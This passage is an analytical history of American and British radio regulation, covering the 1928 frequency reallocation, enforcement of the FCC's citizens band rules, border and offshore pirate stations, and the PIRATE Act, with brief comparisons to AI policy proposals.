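The commission used its new power on existing stations as well as newcomers. It gave existing stations temporary permits in May 1927 and told them to file full applications by January 1928. On 25 May 1928, in General Order 32, it notified 164 of the more than 600 stations that it would refuse their applications unless they showed at a hearing in Washington that they served the public interest. Many were around Chicago and New York, where the airwaves were most crowded. Thirty-six stations offered no defence and lost their place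 on the air on 1 August. Others surrendered their licences, merged with neighbours or lost at the hearing. The commission counted 62 eliminations and 81 survivors, which leaves 21 of the 164 unaccounted for. It cut the power of many survivors or moved them to worse frequencies.

Most of the eliminated stations were small and had little money. Educational stations also did badly, because the commission usually made them share a frequency with a commercial station and broadcast only by day, when few working adults could listen. One of the wealthier stations eliminated, WOK in the Chicago area, belonged to the American Bond and Mortgage Company, which tried to stay on the air without a licence. Radio Broadcast's *The Courts Strengthen Commission's Position* reported that federal judge Wilkerson, who had earlier ruled for Zenith, had ordered the company to stop and had held that the commission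 could close stations without violating the constitutional protection of property.

General Order 40 took effect at three in the morning on 11 November 1928, and most American stations had to change frequency. The commission divided the band into 96 channels, 10 kilohertz apart, and left six to Canada. Forty of the others became clear channels, each generally limited to one station nationwide at night, and most of those stations eventually transmitted at 50,000 watts. Another 44 went to regional stations, mostly at up to 1,000 watts. All the local stations, at 100 watts, shared the last six channels, with 53 of them on 1,310 kilohertz. WCCO in Minneapolis got a clear channel, which is why it is protected from the Memphis station at night. WJAZ ended up sharing a frequency with other Chicago stations. A trade magazine's survey found reception much improved overall, though critics said the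 commission had divided stations into haves and have-nots.

### Did Hoover cause the breakdown?

The traditional account is that interference forced Congress to act. In 1959 the economist Ronald Coase accepted that this was the motive but argued that the government could have sold frequencies as people sell land. Thomas Hazlett, a former chief economist of the FCC, argues that Congress understood that option and rejected it.

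According to Hazlett's *The Political Spectrum*, as summarised in a review published by the Hoover Institution, Hoover's department had already worked out how to recognise stations' rights to their frequencies, and there was little interference until the department stopped enforcing those rights. Hoover told a conference in 1925 that more and more messages were on the air "without destroying each other". He later wrote in his memoirs that the success of the voluntary system had been one of the obstacles to getting a law passed. Hazlett infers that Hoover let chaos develop to push Congress into action.

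Hazlett's other main evidence is *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station*, decided by a county court in Chicago late in 1926. The *Chicago Tribune*'s station, WGN, had used 302.8 metres since December 1925. In September 1926, according to the legal study site Study Buddy Pro, a competing station moved to the same wavelength or to one less than 50 kilohertz away. According to CaseBriefsCo's *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station, Inc*, the newspaper argued that it had used the wavelength first and for a long time, that it had spent money on the station and that the public knew where to find it. The judge ordered the rival to stay at least 50 kilohertz away. Hazlett sees this as the start of a common-law property right in frequencies, based on first use. He argues that Congress then abolished it in a bargain with the established broadcasters, who accepted public-interest conditions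 in return for protection against new competitors.

Moss and Fein agree that Congress rejected ownership knowingly, but they think lawmakers had a respectable reason. Frequencies were scarce and radio was politically powerful, so a few owners might control what the public heard. In January 1926 Senator James Couzens asked the Commerce Department's lawyer whether one buyer could monopolise Chicago by buying up its stations, since the department normally let a licence go with the equipment. The lawyer replied that there was no sign of a monopoly yet, which did not satisfy Couzens. Representative Luther Johnson argued that if a trust bought every newspaper, competitors could start new ones, but they could not start new radio stations because the number of stations was limited. Moss and Fein also cite the ban on licences for companies in which foreigners controlled more than a fifth of the voting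 stock. The ban left existing stations with fewer possible buyers, so it is hard to explain as a favour to their owners.

The dates count against the idea that *Oak Leaves* provoked the Act. The House passed its bill on 15 March 1926, a month before the Zenith ruling, and the Senate passed its own on 2 July, six days before Donovan's opinion. Charlotte Twight, whom Moss and Fein cite, makes a similar objection. The historian Hugh Aitken, who is more sympathetic to Hazlett, answers that *Oak Leaves* was widely discussed and might have determined the future of broadcasting. That could help explain the December resolution, but Congress was already hostile to private ownership of frequencies. The same dates weaken the theory that Hoover needed chaos to get his law, although the chaos may have hurried the two chambers into a compromise.

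There is also little proof that Hoover planned the breakdown. He had Donovan's legal advice, and he probably could not appeal, because Wilkerson had acquitted the defendants in a criminal trial and American prosecutors generally cannot appeal an acquittal. He could still have urged stations to keep to their frequencies voluntarily, and Moss and Fein accept that he seems not to have tried.

Hazlett's account is more convincing for the years before 1926, when most stations kept to their assignments. The worst interference came after enforcement ended. Hoover did call the situation "simply intolerable" in *The Urgent Need for Radio Legislation* in 1923, but he was campaigning for a law at the time. Stronger evidence against Hazlett is that by 1925 the department could find only two hours a week for WJAZ. Order therefore depended on keeping newcomers largely off the air, which the department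 had no legal power to do. The Hoover Institution's reviewer writes that the 1923 ruling had confirmed the department's authority to enforce limits on frequency and time. But in that ruling Van Orsdel decided only that Hoover must issue the licence and choose a wavelength, and said nothing about enforcing hours.

Nobody knows whether the courts could have kept order by themselves, because Congress stepped in a few months after *Oak Leaves*. That case produced a temporary order between stations in one city, and a county judge in Chicago had no obvious way to silence a station in another state whose signal reached the city at night.

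The later record fits Hazlett's account of who gained. By the end of 1938, according to the Federal Judicial Center, 341 of the 660 commercial stations belonged to one of three national networks, and network stations used 97% of the country's night-time broadcasting power. Moss and Fein concede that regulators favoured commercial broadcasters over religious and political ones from the start, but correctly reply that this does not prove a deal in 1927. The record gives some support to Tom Wheeler's complaint that licensing comes to serve the licence holders, although the commission itself created much of their advantage when it assigned the clear channels in 1928.

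## Citizens band radio and rules on personal use

In 1928 the Federal Radio Commission had a little over 600 stations to sort out. Fifty years later its successor, the FCC, had 13.4 million licensees in citizens band (CB) radio alone, a service that let ordinary people talk to each other over a few miles with a cheap two-way set. From 1965 to 1975 the FCC prohibited them from using CB to talk for fun.

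### A service for short, useful messages

The FCC created a citizens radio service in 1945 for people who did not qualify for specialised services, such as those for aircraft, railways and the police. It expected shops to use the service to call their delivery vans, and hunters to call back to camp. Few people took it up, because nobody sold suitable cheap sets for its frequencies. By 1958 the FCC had issued only 40,000 licences, according to *Actions Taken or Needed To Curb Widespread Abuse of the Citizens Band* (1975), an audit by the General Accounting Office, which examined federal agencies for Congress. In 1958 the FCC opened a new class of licence, Class D, around 27 megahertz, where sets cost less to make. An early article in Time magazine put the price of two sets and an aerial at about $300.

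Applicants for a CB licence did not have to show that they needed a radio. Hobbyists already had the amateur service, but an amateur licence was harder to get, and some used CB instead. In 1960 the FCC specified which messages it permitted and commented that these did not include hobby talk. Licensees could contact other people's stations only to exchange "substantive messages" about their business or personal affairs. In 1964 the FCC adopted a stricter rule that banned using a citizens station "as a hobby or diversion", which it defined as operating the station "as an activity in and of itself". It later published a dozen examples of such use, mostly talk about the equipment or talk for the pleasure of using it.

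Lafayette Radio Electronics, which made CB equipment and held a CB licence, asked the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, to strike down the rule. The judges heard the case on 26 April 1965, the day the rule took effect, and rejected the challenge as soon as the lawyers had finished. Judge Henry Friendly then explained their reasons in *Lafayette Radio Electronics Corporation v. the United States of America* (1965).

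Lafayette accepted that the FCC could confine the aviation service to talk about aviation. But Congress had barred the FCC from censoring radio, and Lafayette argued that in a service open to everyone for personal affairs, people must be free to say what they like within the ordinary limits on speech. Friendly answered that 700,000 Class D licensees shared 23 channels and several thousand more joined each month, so "if everybody could say anything, many could say nothing". Because the FCC did not limit the number of users, he reasoned, it might have to limit what they did. Lafayette also complained that the rule banned chat about radios but allowed equally trivial chat between sports fans. Friendly replied that talk about equipment had been filling the channels, and that the FCC could wait to see whether other small talk became a problem.

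Lafayette's last argument was that the rule was too vague. Friendly thought that a licensee in doubt could ask the FCC, whose lawyers had assured the court that it would warn people before fining them or revoking their licences, except in flagrant cases. The FCC could do this only if it knew whom to warn.

### What people did on the air

In September 1966 the FCC's chairman, Rosel Hyde, warned the CB industry that the commission might have to stop issuing new licences unless violations fell, according to Electronics World's *For the Record* (1967). The FCC kept issuing licences, and by June 1971 there were 868,000 CB stations, according to GAO's *Fundamental Changes Needed To Achieve Effective Enforcement Of Radio Communication Regulations* (1972). In March 1971 the FCC's own field engineers had told the commission that violations were rampant, that the "anarchy" among CB users had spread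 to other radio services, and that weak enforcement was to blame.

The FCC received 31,000 complaints about CB violations in fiscal 1975, including 250 requests for investigation from members of Congress. They made up 55% of all its complaints about radio interference. In fiscal 1974, which ended that June, it had cited 9,600 violations. More than 100 regulations governed CB, but six of them accounted for about 70% of the citations:

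| Rule | Violations cited, fiscal 1974 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Give your call sign at the start and end of each transmission | 2,398 | 25% |
| Use only the permitted channels | 1,247 | 13% |
| Talk for no more than five minutes, then stay silent for five | 1,054 | 11% |
| Do not talk as a hobby or diversion | 874 | 9% |
| Do not transmit to test or discuss equipment | 692 | 7% |
| Keep the aerial within the height limit | 535 | 6% |

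These figures are a better guide to what the FCC could prove than to how people behaved. An engineer can measure an aerial in minutes, but to show that a conversation was a hobby, FCC staff had to record it, transcribe it and judge its content. Even the most common violation, breaking the rule on call signs, was hard to punish. Many users called themselves names like Silver Fox, Bootlegger or Mule Skinner on the air. Anybody listening could hear the violation, but the FCC often issued no citation because it could not identify the station.

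Hobby talk made CB less useful to some of the people it was meant for. GAO surveyed businesses whose CB licences were about to expire in the spring of 1974. Of those that answered the question, 62% said that half or fewer of their calls got through at the first attempt, and 31% did not intend to renew. Among those giving up their licences, 80% mentioned channels congested with hobby talk as a reason. The survey was small, with 339 usable replies, and covered only licences near expiry. Still, the answers support Friendly's view that unlimited chat would crowd out other users, and they suggest that the hobby rule served a practical purpose.

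### Four teams for the whole country

The FCC had placed its 19 fixed monitoring stations, an outgrowth of the Second World War, away from cities to pick up distant signals. Its engineers estimated that the stations could not effectively monitor 90% of the transmitters on the air, including CB sets, whose signals normally traveled only a few miles. The fixed stations still took up 94% of the monitoring effort in fiscal 1971. Staff in vehicles found 5.2 violations per day of work, compared with 0.6 at the fixed stations.

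In March 1971 the engineers asked for 13 mobile teams, each with eight engineers and two clerks, to police CB nationwide. The FCC set up four in 1973 and 1974 and then ran out of money for more. A team would spend several evenings in a city with tape recorders and direction-finding equipment, tracing one signal after another. GAO's auditors went along and found that locating a single violator could take an hour. The work was sometimes dangerous. In Columbus, Ohio, a CB operator hit an FCC inspector and threatened to use a gun, and the city attorney declined to prosecute.

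After each visit the team measured whether people were obeying the rules better. The auditors doubted the results because the team often measured on a Sunday evening, when people probably used CB differently from the rest of the week. The FCC's engineers finished a fuller study in 1976 and concluded that the visits did improve compliance and that more frequent visits would improve it further. But few places could expect a second visit soon. By 1978 the FCC had five special CB units, and the one in Powder Springs, Georgia, covered seven states with eight employees and aimed for one operation a month. GAO's *The Role of Field Operations in the Federal Communications Commission's Regulatory Structure* (1978) reports that the Powder Springs supervisor preferred to reach many people with some enforcement rather than return to the same towns.

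Education might have been cheaper, and GAO suggested sending new licensees a free, simple version of the rules. In 1975 a licensee who wanted to read the rules had to buy a copy for $5.35, more than the $4 licence fee. The FCC's engineers later ranked education as the least cost-effective way to improve compliance, but the bureau that issued the licences disagreed.

### The price of breaking a rule

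From 1962 the FCC could fine a CB licensee $100 for each rule he broke, up to $500. It usually cut the $100 to $25, and until 1970 it seldom fined first offenders. In fiscal 1974 it assessed $264,000 in 1,159 cases and received 696 payments totalling $55,011. It could ask the Justice Department to collect the rest but generally did not, because federal prosecutors were reluctant to take on small debts.

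There were 1.1 million CB licences six months after that fiscal year ended, so the fines came to about 5 cents per licence, or about 6 cents if divided among the 868,000 stations of 1971. Roughly one licensee in 1,600 paid a fine. A licence then cost $20 for five years, or $4 a year, so the average licensee paid about 80 times as much for the licence as in fines. Those who were fined paid $79 on average, and someone who ran an illegal station every night was more likely to encounter an FCC van than someone who chatted now and then. But for occasional users, the fines can hardly have mattered.

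The law was even more lenient toward people without a licence. The FCC could fine only licensees, so it sent everyone else warning letters and referred the worst cases for criminal prosecution. When it inspected trucks with CB radios, nearly 57% of the operators had no licence, which meant they had avoided both the licence fee and the risk of a fine. The FCC estimated that unlicensed operators made up a third of serious violators, and other estimates ran from 50% to 80% of all violators. The FCC asked Congress for the power to fine them, and Congress granted it in February 1978, with a maximum of $2,000 per violation. By then the number of users had far outgrown the enforcement staff. In fiscal 1977, field offices had issued just over 1,400 CB fines, or about one for every 9,500 of the licensees that GAO counted a year later.

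Truckers used CB to warn each other about police radar and open weigh stations. Of 45 states that answered GAO's questions, 42 reported people using CB to break laws or avoid the police, and 20 called it a serious problem. In 1973 the Pennsylvania state police asked the FCC to identify the truckers so that the police could prosecute them for obstructing officers. The FCC felt bound to refuse because federal law prohibited it from disclosing the conversations it monitored, though it could still use its own evidence in its own cases. After two enforcement drives in 1974, the Justice Department prosecuted 29 truckers for violating CB rules, and all of them pleaded guilty or were convicted.

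Those convictions did not change the Justice Department's general opinion. That February its Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), which advises the Attorney General, had described the CB rules as "virtually unenforceable". According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's summary of OLC's *FCC enforcement relating to citizen band radios* (1974), the lawyers reasoned that anyone could easily get a radio, that violations were common and hard to detect, and that prosecutors and judges thought them "harmless" and were unwilling to pursue them. The last reason bears on Perault's proposal that prosecutors should apply existing law to harmful uses of AI, because prosecutors must first consider an offence worth a trial. They are much more likely to think that of fraud than of a chat about aerials, so the failure of the hobby rule is weak evidence against enforcing fraud law, but stronger evidence against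 restricting many ordinary uses that individually do no obvious harm.

### A code in every transmitter

CB radio owners often did not identify themselves on air, so in February 1975 the FCC proposed that every new set contain an automatic transmitter identification system, which would send a code whenever someone used the radio. Field engineers could then read the code instead of tracking down the signal. Rypinski (1976), in *Equipment for an automatic transmitter identification system (ATIS)*, described equipment that sent the code as a burst of data lasting a fraction of a second. Rypinski, who worked for the California company Rydax, called it simple, reliable and cheap enough for universal use.

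The FCC liked the idea but listed serious problems. A code identifies a transmitter, so someone would have to register the owner of each set and update the record whenever the set changed owners. The FCC did not plan to alter existing sets, many of which were made by companies no longer in business. It expected that most sets would not have the code for six to eight years, and that some owners would then tamper with theirs. It also worried about raising the price of radios during a recession, and it had not decided whether users should be able to hear the code.

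The FCC never required CB sets to transmit an identifying code, and in 1978 its teams were still tracing violators with direction finders. The commission's own doubts probably explain much of this. Delay also made the plan less useful, because each year without a decision put millions more sets without a code into cars and homes. AP's guide to CB (1977) reported that annual sales passed a million in 1973, more than doubled in 1974, and doubled again in each of the next two years. By 1977, about 20 million sets were in use.

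### The end of the hobby rule and the licence

The FCC gave up the hobby rule first. In August 1975 it took chitchat and talk about equipment off the list of prohibited uses, but did not add them to the list of permitted ones. It said it would rely on voluntary compliance and concentrate enforcement on excessive power, obscenity, malicious interference and missing call signs. GAO thought this was a reasonable use of a small staff. The rule book that the commission sold the following April, FCC's *Part 95 Citizens Radio Service* (1976), opened with speech bubbles in CB slang.

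The licence requirement lasted longer, but it became a weaker check on users. In 1975, an examiner spent about two minutes on each application. FCC commissioner James Quello wrote in the Detroit News' *CB Radio* (1976) that about 600,000 applications arrived each month in early 1976. The FCC began to let buyers transmit on a temporary permit as soon as they had posted the form. Quello also wrote that the post office had returned 5,000 to 6,000 applications because of wrong or outdated addresses, so even the FCC's records of law-abiding users had gaps.

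President Ford's staff considered abolishing the licence that summer. On 1 June 1976 they met manufacturers and CB organisations, expecting them to welcome the idea, but all of them opposed it. According to a memo in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Citizen's Band Radio* (1976), these groups believed the licence reminded users that they were responsible for how they operated their sets. The president's Council of Economic Advisers thought licensing had no value for law enforcement. Neither side gave evidence, but the low fines and the false names used on the air make the economists' view more convincing. Ford's staff dropped the idea because the people it would have helped did not want it.

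Six years later, in August 1982, Congress passed a bill that let the FCC stop licensing CB users. Mayer (1982) reported the reasons in *FCC Ready to Set Aside CB License Requirement*, a Washington Post story. The FCC approved every application automatically, and both Congress and the commission believed that this process had few if any benefits and tied up employees. Applications had fallen from a peak of a million a month to 55,000, and about 2 million people, roughly 10% of users, had no licence anyway. A senior aide to the FCC chairman said that people would in future only have to "buy a radio and turn it on".

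The FCC ended individual CB licences in 1983 and published rewritten rules that June. FCC's *Citizens Band (CB) Radio Service* describes a short-distance voice service for the "personal or business activities of the general public". The rules still limited the equipment and how people used it. In 2010, they still prohibited CB contacts between stations more than 250 kilometres apart, according to the amateur radio association ARRL. Licence-free use was becoming normal for small personal radios. A later fact sheet, FCC's *Part 95 Personal Radio Service Reform*, explains that people can use most such devices, including walkie-talkies, without individual licences.

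British users also broke the law before the government changed it. CB was illegal, but many people used imported American sets on frequencies that model aircraft flyers relied on for radio control. The flyers warned that a model out of control could kill someone. The government legalised CB in November 1981, but on different frequencies and with a different type of signal, so the American sets remained illegal. Users needed a licence until 2006.

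### What users gained and what others lost

CB gave millions of people a way to talk from a moving vehicle, years before mobile phones. The FCC reserved channel 9 for emergencies, and volunteer groups monitored it. Officials in two of the states that GAO questioned said the benefits far outweighed the problems, because truckers told the police about accidents, drunk drivers and obstacles on the road. Missouri's highway patrol set up a formal programme to work with CB users. A study for the federal civil defence agency, *The Role of the Citizens Band Radio Service and Travelers Information Stations*, concluded that CB operators were a valuable resource in emergencies, despite the technical limits of their sets. Nobody seems to have counted the lives or hours saved, and most of the talk was presumably company for people on long drives. The FCC's purposes for the service did not cover that kind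 of talk until 1975.

Much of the harm from CB radio fell on neighbours. A transmitter also gives off weak signals at multiples of its intended frequency, and twice CB's 27 megahertz is 54, the bottom edge of American television channel 2. FCC staff estimated, with great uncertainty, that CB would disturb the television reception of between 3 and 21 million people in fiscal 1979. In a 1977 report they attributed about 55% of the complaints partly to transmitters that did not suppress these extra signals well enough. They thought filters on CB stations and television sets would cure about 40% of the interference and reduce another 30%. A licensee who used his set only for business could still have disturbed his neighbour's reception, so the hobby rule would have done little for that neighbour beyond reducing the hours of interference.

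Much of the congestion eased without better enforcement. The FCC increased the number of channels from 23 to 40 in 1976, and the fall in applications by 1982 suggests that many people had lost interest. The harm to other radio users lasted longer. Model aircraft flyers in the United States had six channels between the CB ones. Model Aviation (1982) described a petition in which the Academy of Model Aeronautics told the FCC that crowding and illegally powerful CB sets had made all six "nearly useless". The FCC had banned the sale of the amplifiers that CB users bought to boost their power in 1975, but flyers were still complaining seven years later.

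## Unlicensed stations at home, offshore and across borders

Unlicensed CB users lived where an FCC van could reach them. But some broadcasters who had lost a licence, or had no hope of getting one, put their transmitters in another country or on a ship and kept broadcasting to the same audience.

### A Kansas doctor loses his licence

John Brinkley ran a hospital in Milford, Kansas, and grew rich by implanting slivers of goat gland in patients who hoped to regain their youth. He advertised the business on his radio station, KFKB. He also hosted a daily programme, the "medical question box", on which he answered letters from listeners describing their symptoms. He usually told them to buy his own medicines, which the public knew only by number. Druggists paid a fee on certain sales of these medicines, which went to the station. Justice Robb (1931), in *KFKB Broadcasting Ass'n v. Federal Radio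 Commission*, described one day's broadcast in which Brinkley prescribed for 44 people he had never met and recommended his own preparations to 34 of them.

The Federal Radio Commission refused to renew the licence in June 1930. It found that diagnosing strangers by letter endangered public health, and that Brinkley ran the station only in his own interest. It had no complaint about KFKB's frequency or power. His company appealed and called the decision censorship, which the 1927 Act prohibited. Robb answered that the commission had not inspected any programme before it was broadcast, and that it could consider an applicant's past conduct. He added that the commission had to consider the quality of the service because frequencies were limited.

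The commission enforced this rule on use without much trouble, because Brinkley broadcast under his own name on a known frequency and had to come back to renew his license.

### A bigger transmitter in Mexico

The chamber of commerce in Del Rio, Texas, invited Brinkley to build a new station across the Rio Grande in Villa Acuña. Mexican officials were glad to have him because the United States and Canada had divided the broadcasting channels between themselves, according to the local historian Doug Braudaway in *Radio XER & XERA*. The station, XER, opened in 1931. A year later it had permission to use 500,000 watts, ten times the power of the largest American clear-channel stations. A listener in Philadelphia might lose the comedy *Amos 'n' Andy* to Brinkley talking about sex, according to the magazine Texas Co-op Power.

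In an October 1932 address printed in the trade magazine Broadcasting, the speaker called American broadcasters "helpless" because there was no treaty and the commission had no power over a station on foreign soil. But Brinkley spoke from a hotel in Del Rio, Texas, and a telephone line carried his voice to the transmitter across the border.

In February 1934 the commission's chairman, E. O. Sykes, asked Congress to require a permit for any American studio that supplied programmes to a foreign station Americans could regularly hear. He did not expect this alone to silence anyone, because Brinkley could still cross the river and talk from there, but he thought it would make such broadcasting "very much harder". The House Committee on Merchant Marine, Radio, and Fisheries' *Regulation of American Broadcasting Companies Operating Across the International Border* (1934) counted five border stations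 that relied on American money and studios, two of them run by people the commission had denied licences. The committee also removed an exemption for programmes that an American station carried at the same time, because Sykes feared that offenders would buy time on a small station nearby to qualify.

Congress adopted the rule that year, and the broadcasters got around it with recordings. Brinkley recorded his talks on discs and sent them over the border. Norman Baker, who ran another Mexican station, did the same from Laredo, Texas, and a jury convicted him of breaking the new law. A federal appeals court reversed the conviction in December 1937. Judge Sibley (1937) wrote in *Baker v. United States* that Congress had prohibited studios that turned sound waves into electricity, or reproduced them, for delivery to a foreign station. A disc reproduces sound only when somebody plays it, and Baker's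 staff played his in Mexico. Sibley acknowledged that Congress might have meant to ban recordings, and Sykes had told the Senate committee's chairman that his draft covered them. But a criminal law has to be clear, which is also why Zenith had won in 1926.

The tax authorities also failed when they sought about $90,000 from the operator of a third border station for 1936 and 1937. Broadcasting's *Station in Mexico Avoids U. S. Tax* (1942) reported that two of three appeal judges ruled against them, holding that none of the station's income came from American sources, although it sold its airtime mainly to American advertisers.

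Mexico's government, unlike Washington, could close XER, and it did so in February 1934, the month Sykes wrote to Congress. Townspeople threatened to lynch the inspector, who came back with troops from elsewhere. Brinkley then negotiated a new permit with the government of Lázaro Cárdenas, and the station reopened in December 1935 as XERA.

The United States eventually got XERA closed permanently by offering Mexico something in return. Six countries signed the *North American Regional Broadcasting Agreement* (1937) in Havana, three days before the ruling in Baker's case, and the United States agreed to clear six frequencies for Mexican stations. The treaty took effect on 29 March 1941, and XERA went off the air that day. Brinkley was in Mexico City trying to renew his permit when his station manager telephoned to say that the army was tearing the station down.

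By then lawsuits in Texas and Arkansas had reduced Brinkley's fortune, and the tax authorities had filed a large claim against him personally. This partly supports Perault's faith in ordinary law, since Brinkley lived and practised in the United States, where courts could reach him. But the judgments came after years of broadcasting and did not close the station.

The treaty did not end border radio either. In 1947 some of Brinkley's former associates opened XERF, a 50,000-watt station, in the same town, and Americans across the country could hear it at night. President Nixon later told the Senate that no agreement had governed the AM band between the two countries since the end of 1967, and he submitted two new ones. The music education site TeachRock's *Border Radio's Powerful Influence* dates the real end of border radio to 1986, when the two governments let low-powered local stations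 use each other's clear channels in the evening. The local signals then drowned out the Mexican ones in many towns.

### Ships off the British coast

Radio Caroline began broadcasting to Britain in March 1964 from a ship anchored off Essex, just outside territorial waters. The BBC played little pop music and was limited in how many records it could broadcast. The National Archives (2017) cites a Gallup poll finding that more than six million of the 19 million adults within range had listened to Caroline in its first three weeks, though the figure is recorded in a public relations firm's note. By July 1967, eight stations were operating off the United Kingdom, some of them on disused sea forts (Hansard, 1967).

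Everybody knew where the ships broadcasting offshore were, but the law made them hard to stop. Edward Short, the Postmaster General, who was responsible for radio, told MPs early in 1967 that no country would "dream of interfering with a ship on the high seas", and that British courts had no jurisdiction over a foreigner on a foreign ship there (Hansard, *Marine, &c., Broadcasting (Offences) Bill*). International radio regulations already prohibited broadcasting from ships at sea, but they placed the duty on governments. The Council of Europe had therefore drafted an agreement, which twelve countries had signed, under which each country would punish its own nationals who ran such stations and anyone who knowingly helped them with equipment, supplies, programmes or advertising.

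The UK Parliament's *Marine, &c. Broadcasting (Offences) Act 1967* (1967) put the agreement into British law. It banned broadcasting from British ships and in British waters, and it made it a crime for a British subject to operate a transmitter on a foreign ship on the high seas. Short called the next two parts "the teeth of the Bill". The first made it an offence to provide the ship or the transmitter, repair the equipment, deliver fuel or food, ferry passengers or hire crew, if the person knew or had good reason to believe that the ship was broadcasting. The second made it an offence to present a show, advertise on it, publish the schedule or supply a record with the intent that a pirate station should play it. The ban on supplying records would have covered Baker's discs.

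Parliament also treated an advertisement as taking place wherever people heard it, so a company could not avoid the law by buying airtime abroad. Offenders faced up to two years in prison, but it was legal to rescue a ship in distress or take a doctor to a sick broadcaster.

In the House of Lords, a peer proposed that prosecutors should have to prove where a station meant its programmes to be heard. Hansard (1967) records the reply that this would make the prosecution's position "impossibly difficult". Liability under the Act can depend on what a supplier knew, but not on the broadcaster's intended audience.

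People still disagree about how much harm the stations did. Short's predecessor, Tony Benn, told the Commons that in February 1965 a lightship had been unable to pass an urgent report ashore for about 30 minutes, because a pirate station was blocking one of its frequencies and another signal was blocking the other. Short mentioned complaints from the lifeboat service and from Italy, where three of the pirates were interfering with domestic broadcasts. The Caroline disc jockey Johnnie Walker later dismissed the safety claims as "government spin".

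The Act came into force at midnight on 14 August 1967, and every station closed except Caroline, which had two ships. Post Office officials logged the dates and exact times of its advertisements. Caroline moved its supply operation to the Netherlands, where a Dutch citizen could stock a foreign ship without breaking British law. In April, according to Hansard (1967), a minister had conceded that each country's law might drive some of the supply trade to its neighbours. Ireland closed its own gap a year later with the Oireachtas' *Broadcasting (Offences) Act, 1968* (1968). Caroline's ships stopped broadcasting on 3 March 1968 because of money problems, to which the advertising ban probably contributed, and were impounded in Amsterdam. The station was later revived, and one of the ships was still afloat in 1976.

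### The part played by Radio 1

Short had promised MPs a popular music programme on the BBC before the end of the summer. He gave it 247 metres, which the BBC was using to supplement its existing light entertainment service, so some people would lose that service. The BBC expected that 80% of the population would eventually receive the new programme. Paul Bryan, for the Conservative opposition, complained that ministers had let a huge audience build up and were now leaving it with "no reasonable replacement". He also argued that the lack of a legal alternative had encouraged the pirates by making them doubt that the government was serious.

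Radio 1 opened on 30 September 1967 and hired several of the pirates' disc jockeys. Most of the offshore stations had closed six weeks earlier, so Radio 1 cannot have driven them off the air. But it gave listeners a legal alternative and presenters a lawful job, which must have made a new pirate station less attractive to both. It offered nothing to the pirates' advertisers, since the BBC did not carry commercials, so only the threat of prosecution could deter them. Caroline faced both the Act and Radio 1 in its last five months, and the surviving evidence does not show which did more damage.

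### American pirates since 2020

The pirate stations that the FCC pursues today are mostly on land, in or near cities such as Miami and New York. They are not especially hard to find, because a pirate broadcaster has to stay on one frequency long enough to gather listeners, and agents can follow the same signal. Agents use a directional aerial to take bearings on the transmitter from two or more places, and the bearings cross at the source. This Week in Amateur Radio reported that the FCC had ordered six vehicles with direction-finding equipment for its new staff. Wheeler's "pirate AI" would not give off a signal that agents could trace in this way.

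Keeping a station shut is harder, because many stop for a while and then return. Congress tried to address this in January 2020 with the Preventing Illegal Radio Abuse Through Enforcement Act, or PIRATE Act, which raised the maximum fine to $100,000 a day and $2 million in total. By 2025, inflation adjustments had raised those limits to $122,661 and $2,453,218. Venta (2020), in *PIRATE Act Signed Into Law*, noted that the FCC would no longer have to send a warning before proposing a fine. The agency must also sweep the five worst markets for pirate radio every year and return within six months. It can penalise property owners and managers who knowingly let a pirate station operate on their premises.

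Congress provided no money with the PIRATE Act. The FCC's *PIRATE Act Report to Congress 2022* (2022) put the cost of implementing it at $11 million and attributed slow progress to the lack of funds and the pandemic. The sweeps began only in the last quarter of 2022. Funding came later, but the FCC has hired just six people under the Act, none in fiscal 2025.

The FCC's *Preventing Illegal Radio Abuse Through Enforcement Act Annual Report to Congress* (2026) lists each case from fiscal 2025, which ran from October 2024 to September 2025. Added up, the cases come to these totals:

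| Outcome, fiscal 2025 | Cases | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Fine proposed | 10 | $750,322 |
| Fine affirmed after an earlier proposal | 6 | $3,551,097 |
| Settlement: payment agreed | 3 | $26,000 |
| Settlement: further sum due only if the operator breaks the terms | the same 3 | $969,440 |

One case accounts for two-thirds of the dollar total of fines affirmed. The FCC ordered Fabrice Polynice to pay $2,391,097 for broadcasting in North Miami, 17 months after proposing the fine. The FCC does not tell Congress how much it has collected in total, but in fiscal 1974 it received only about a fifth of the CB fines it had assessed. The settlements are probably a better guide to what pirate operators can afford. In each, the operator agreed to pay $10,000 or less and promised not to broadcast illegally for twenty years. Jean Marius of Brockton, Massachusetts, will owe another $587,775 if he breaks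 that promise, which gives him a strong reason to keep it if he believes the FCC would collect.

A landlord is easier to deal with than a broadcaster who can move a transmitter overnight. The FCC sent 28 notices to property owners and managers in fiscal 2025, 17 of them as a result of sweeps. Radio World's *Pirate Letters Were Sent to 41 Properties Last Year* gives a higher figure, 41, for the year before. The 2026 report lists no fines against landlords and no count of the stations that left after a notice. Warnings may often be enough, but the FCC has not shown that they are.

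It is unknown whether there are fewer pirate stations than in 2020, because the FCC's annual report does not estimate how many are on the air and its *Pirate Radio Broadcasting Database* (2025) lists only those the agency has acted against. The drop in landlord notices could mean fewer pirates or fewer visits by agents. Congress did not create a legal outlet alongside the new penalties, whereas the British government had launched Radio 1 alongside its own. The FCC has typically included New York City in its sweeps, and on 12 January 2026 it proposed fines against four more people for pirate broadcasting in the New York metropolitan area.

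## Bans on radio devices by what they can do

FCC agents had to trace one transmitter at a time to stop pirate stations and overpowered CB sets. Manufacturers and shops were far fewer than users and easier to find. In 1975, when its field teams could no longer keep up with CB, the FCC began to ban some equipment because of what it could do.

### Amplifiers for CB sets

A CB set could legally transmit at up to 4 watts. Users who wanted more range attached an external amplifier, a separate box that takes in the set's signal and sends it out at much higher power. The amplifier also strengthened the stray signals that interfered with neighbours' television reception.

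ARRL (2016), the association of American radio amateurs, recounted in comments to the FCC that the 1975 rules prohibited CB operators from using any external amplifier. The rules also prohibited anyone from marketing an amplifier that worked between 24 and 35 megahertz, the range around the CB channels, unless it also worked on four amateur bands. The exception protected amateurs, who could lawfully use amplifiers and had a band at 28 to 29.7 megahertz, just above CB.

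Manufacturers used the exception by building amplifiers that covered everything from 7 to 29.7 megahertz, which satisfied the rule. According to ARRL, they marketed these amplifiers only to CB users. These emitted stronger signals at multiples of the intended frequency than other amplifiers, so each one could interfere more with television reception, and complaints kept rising.

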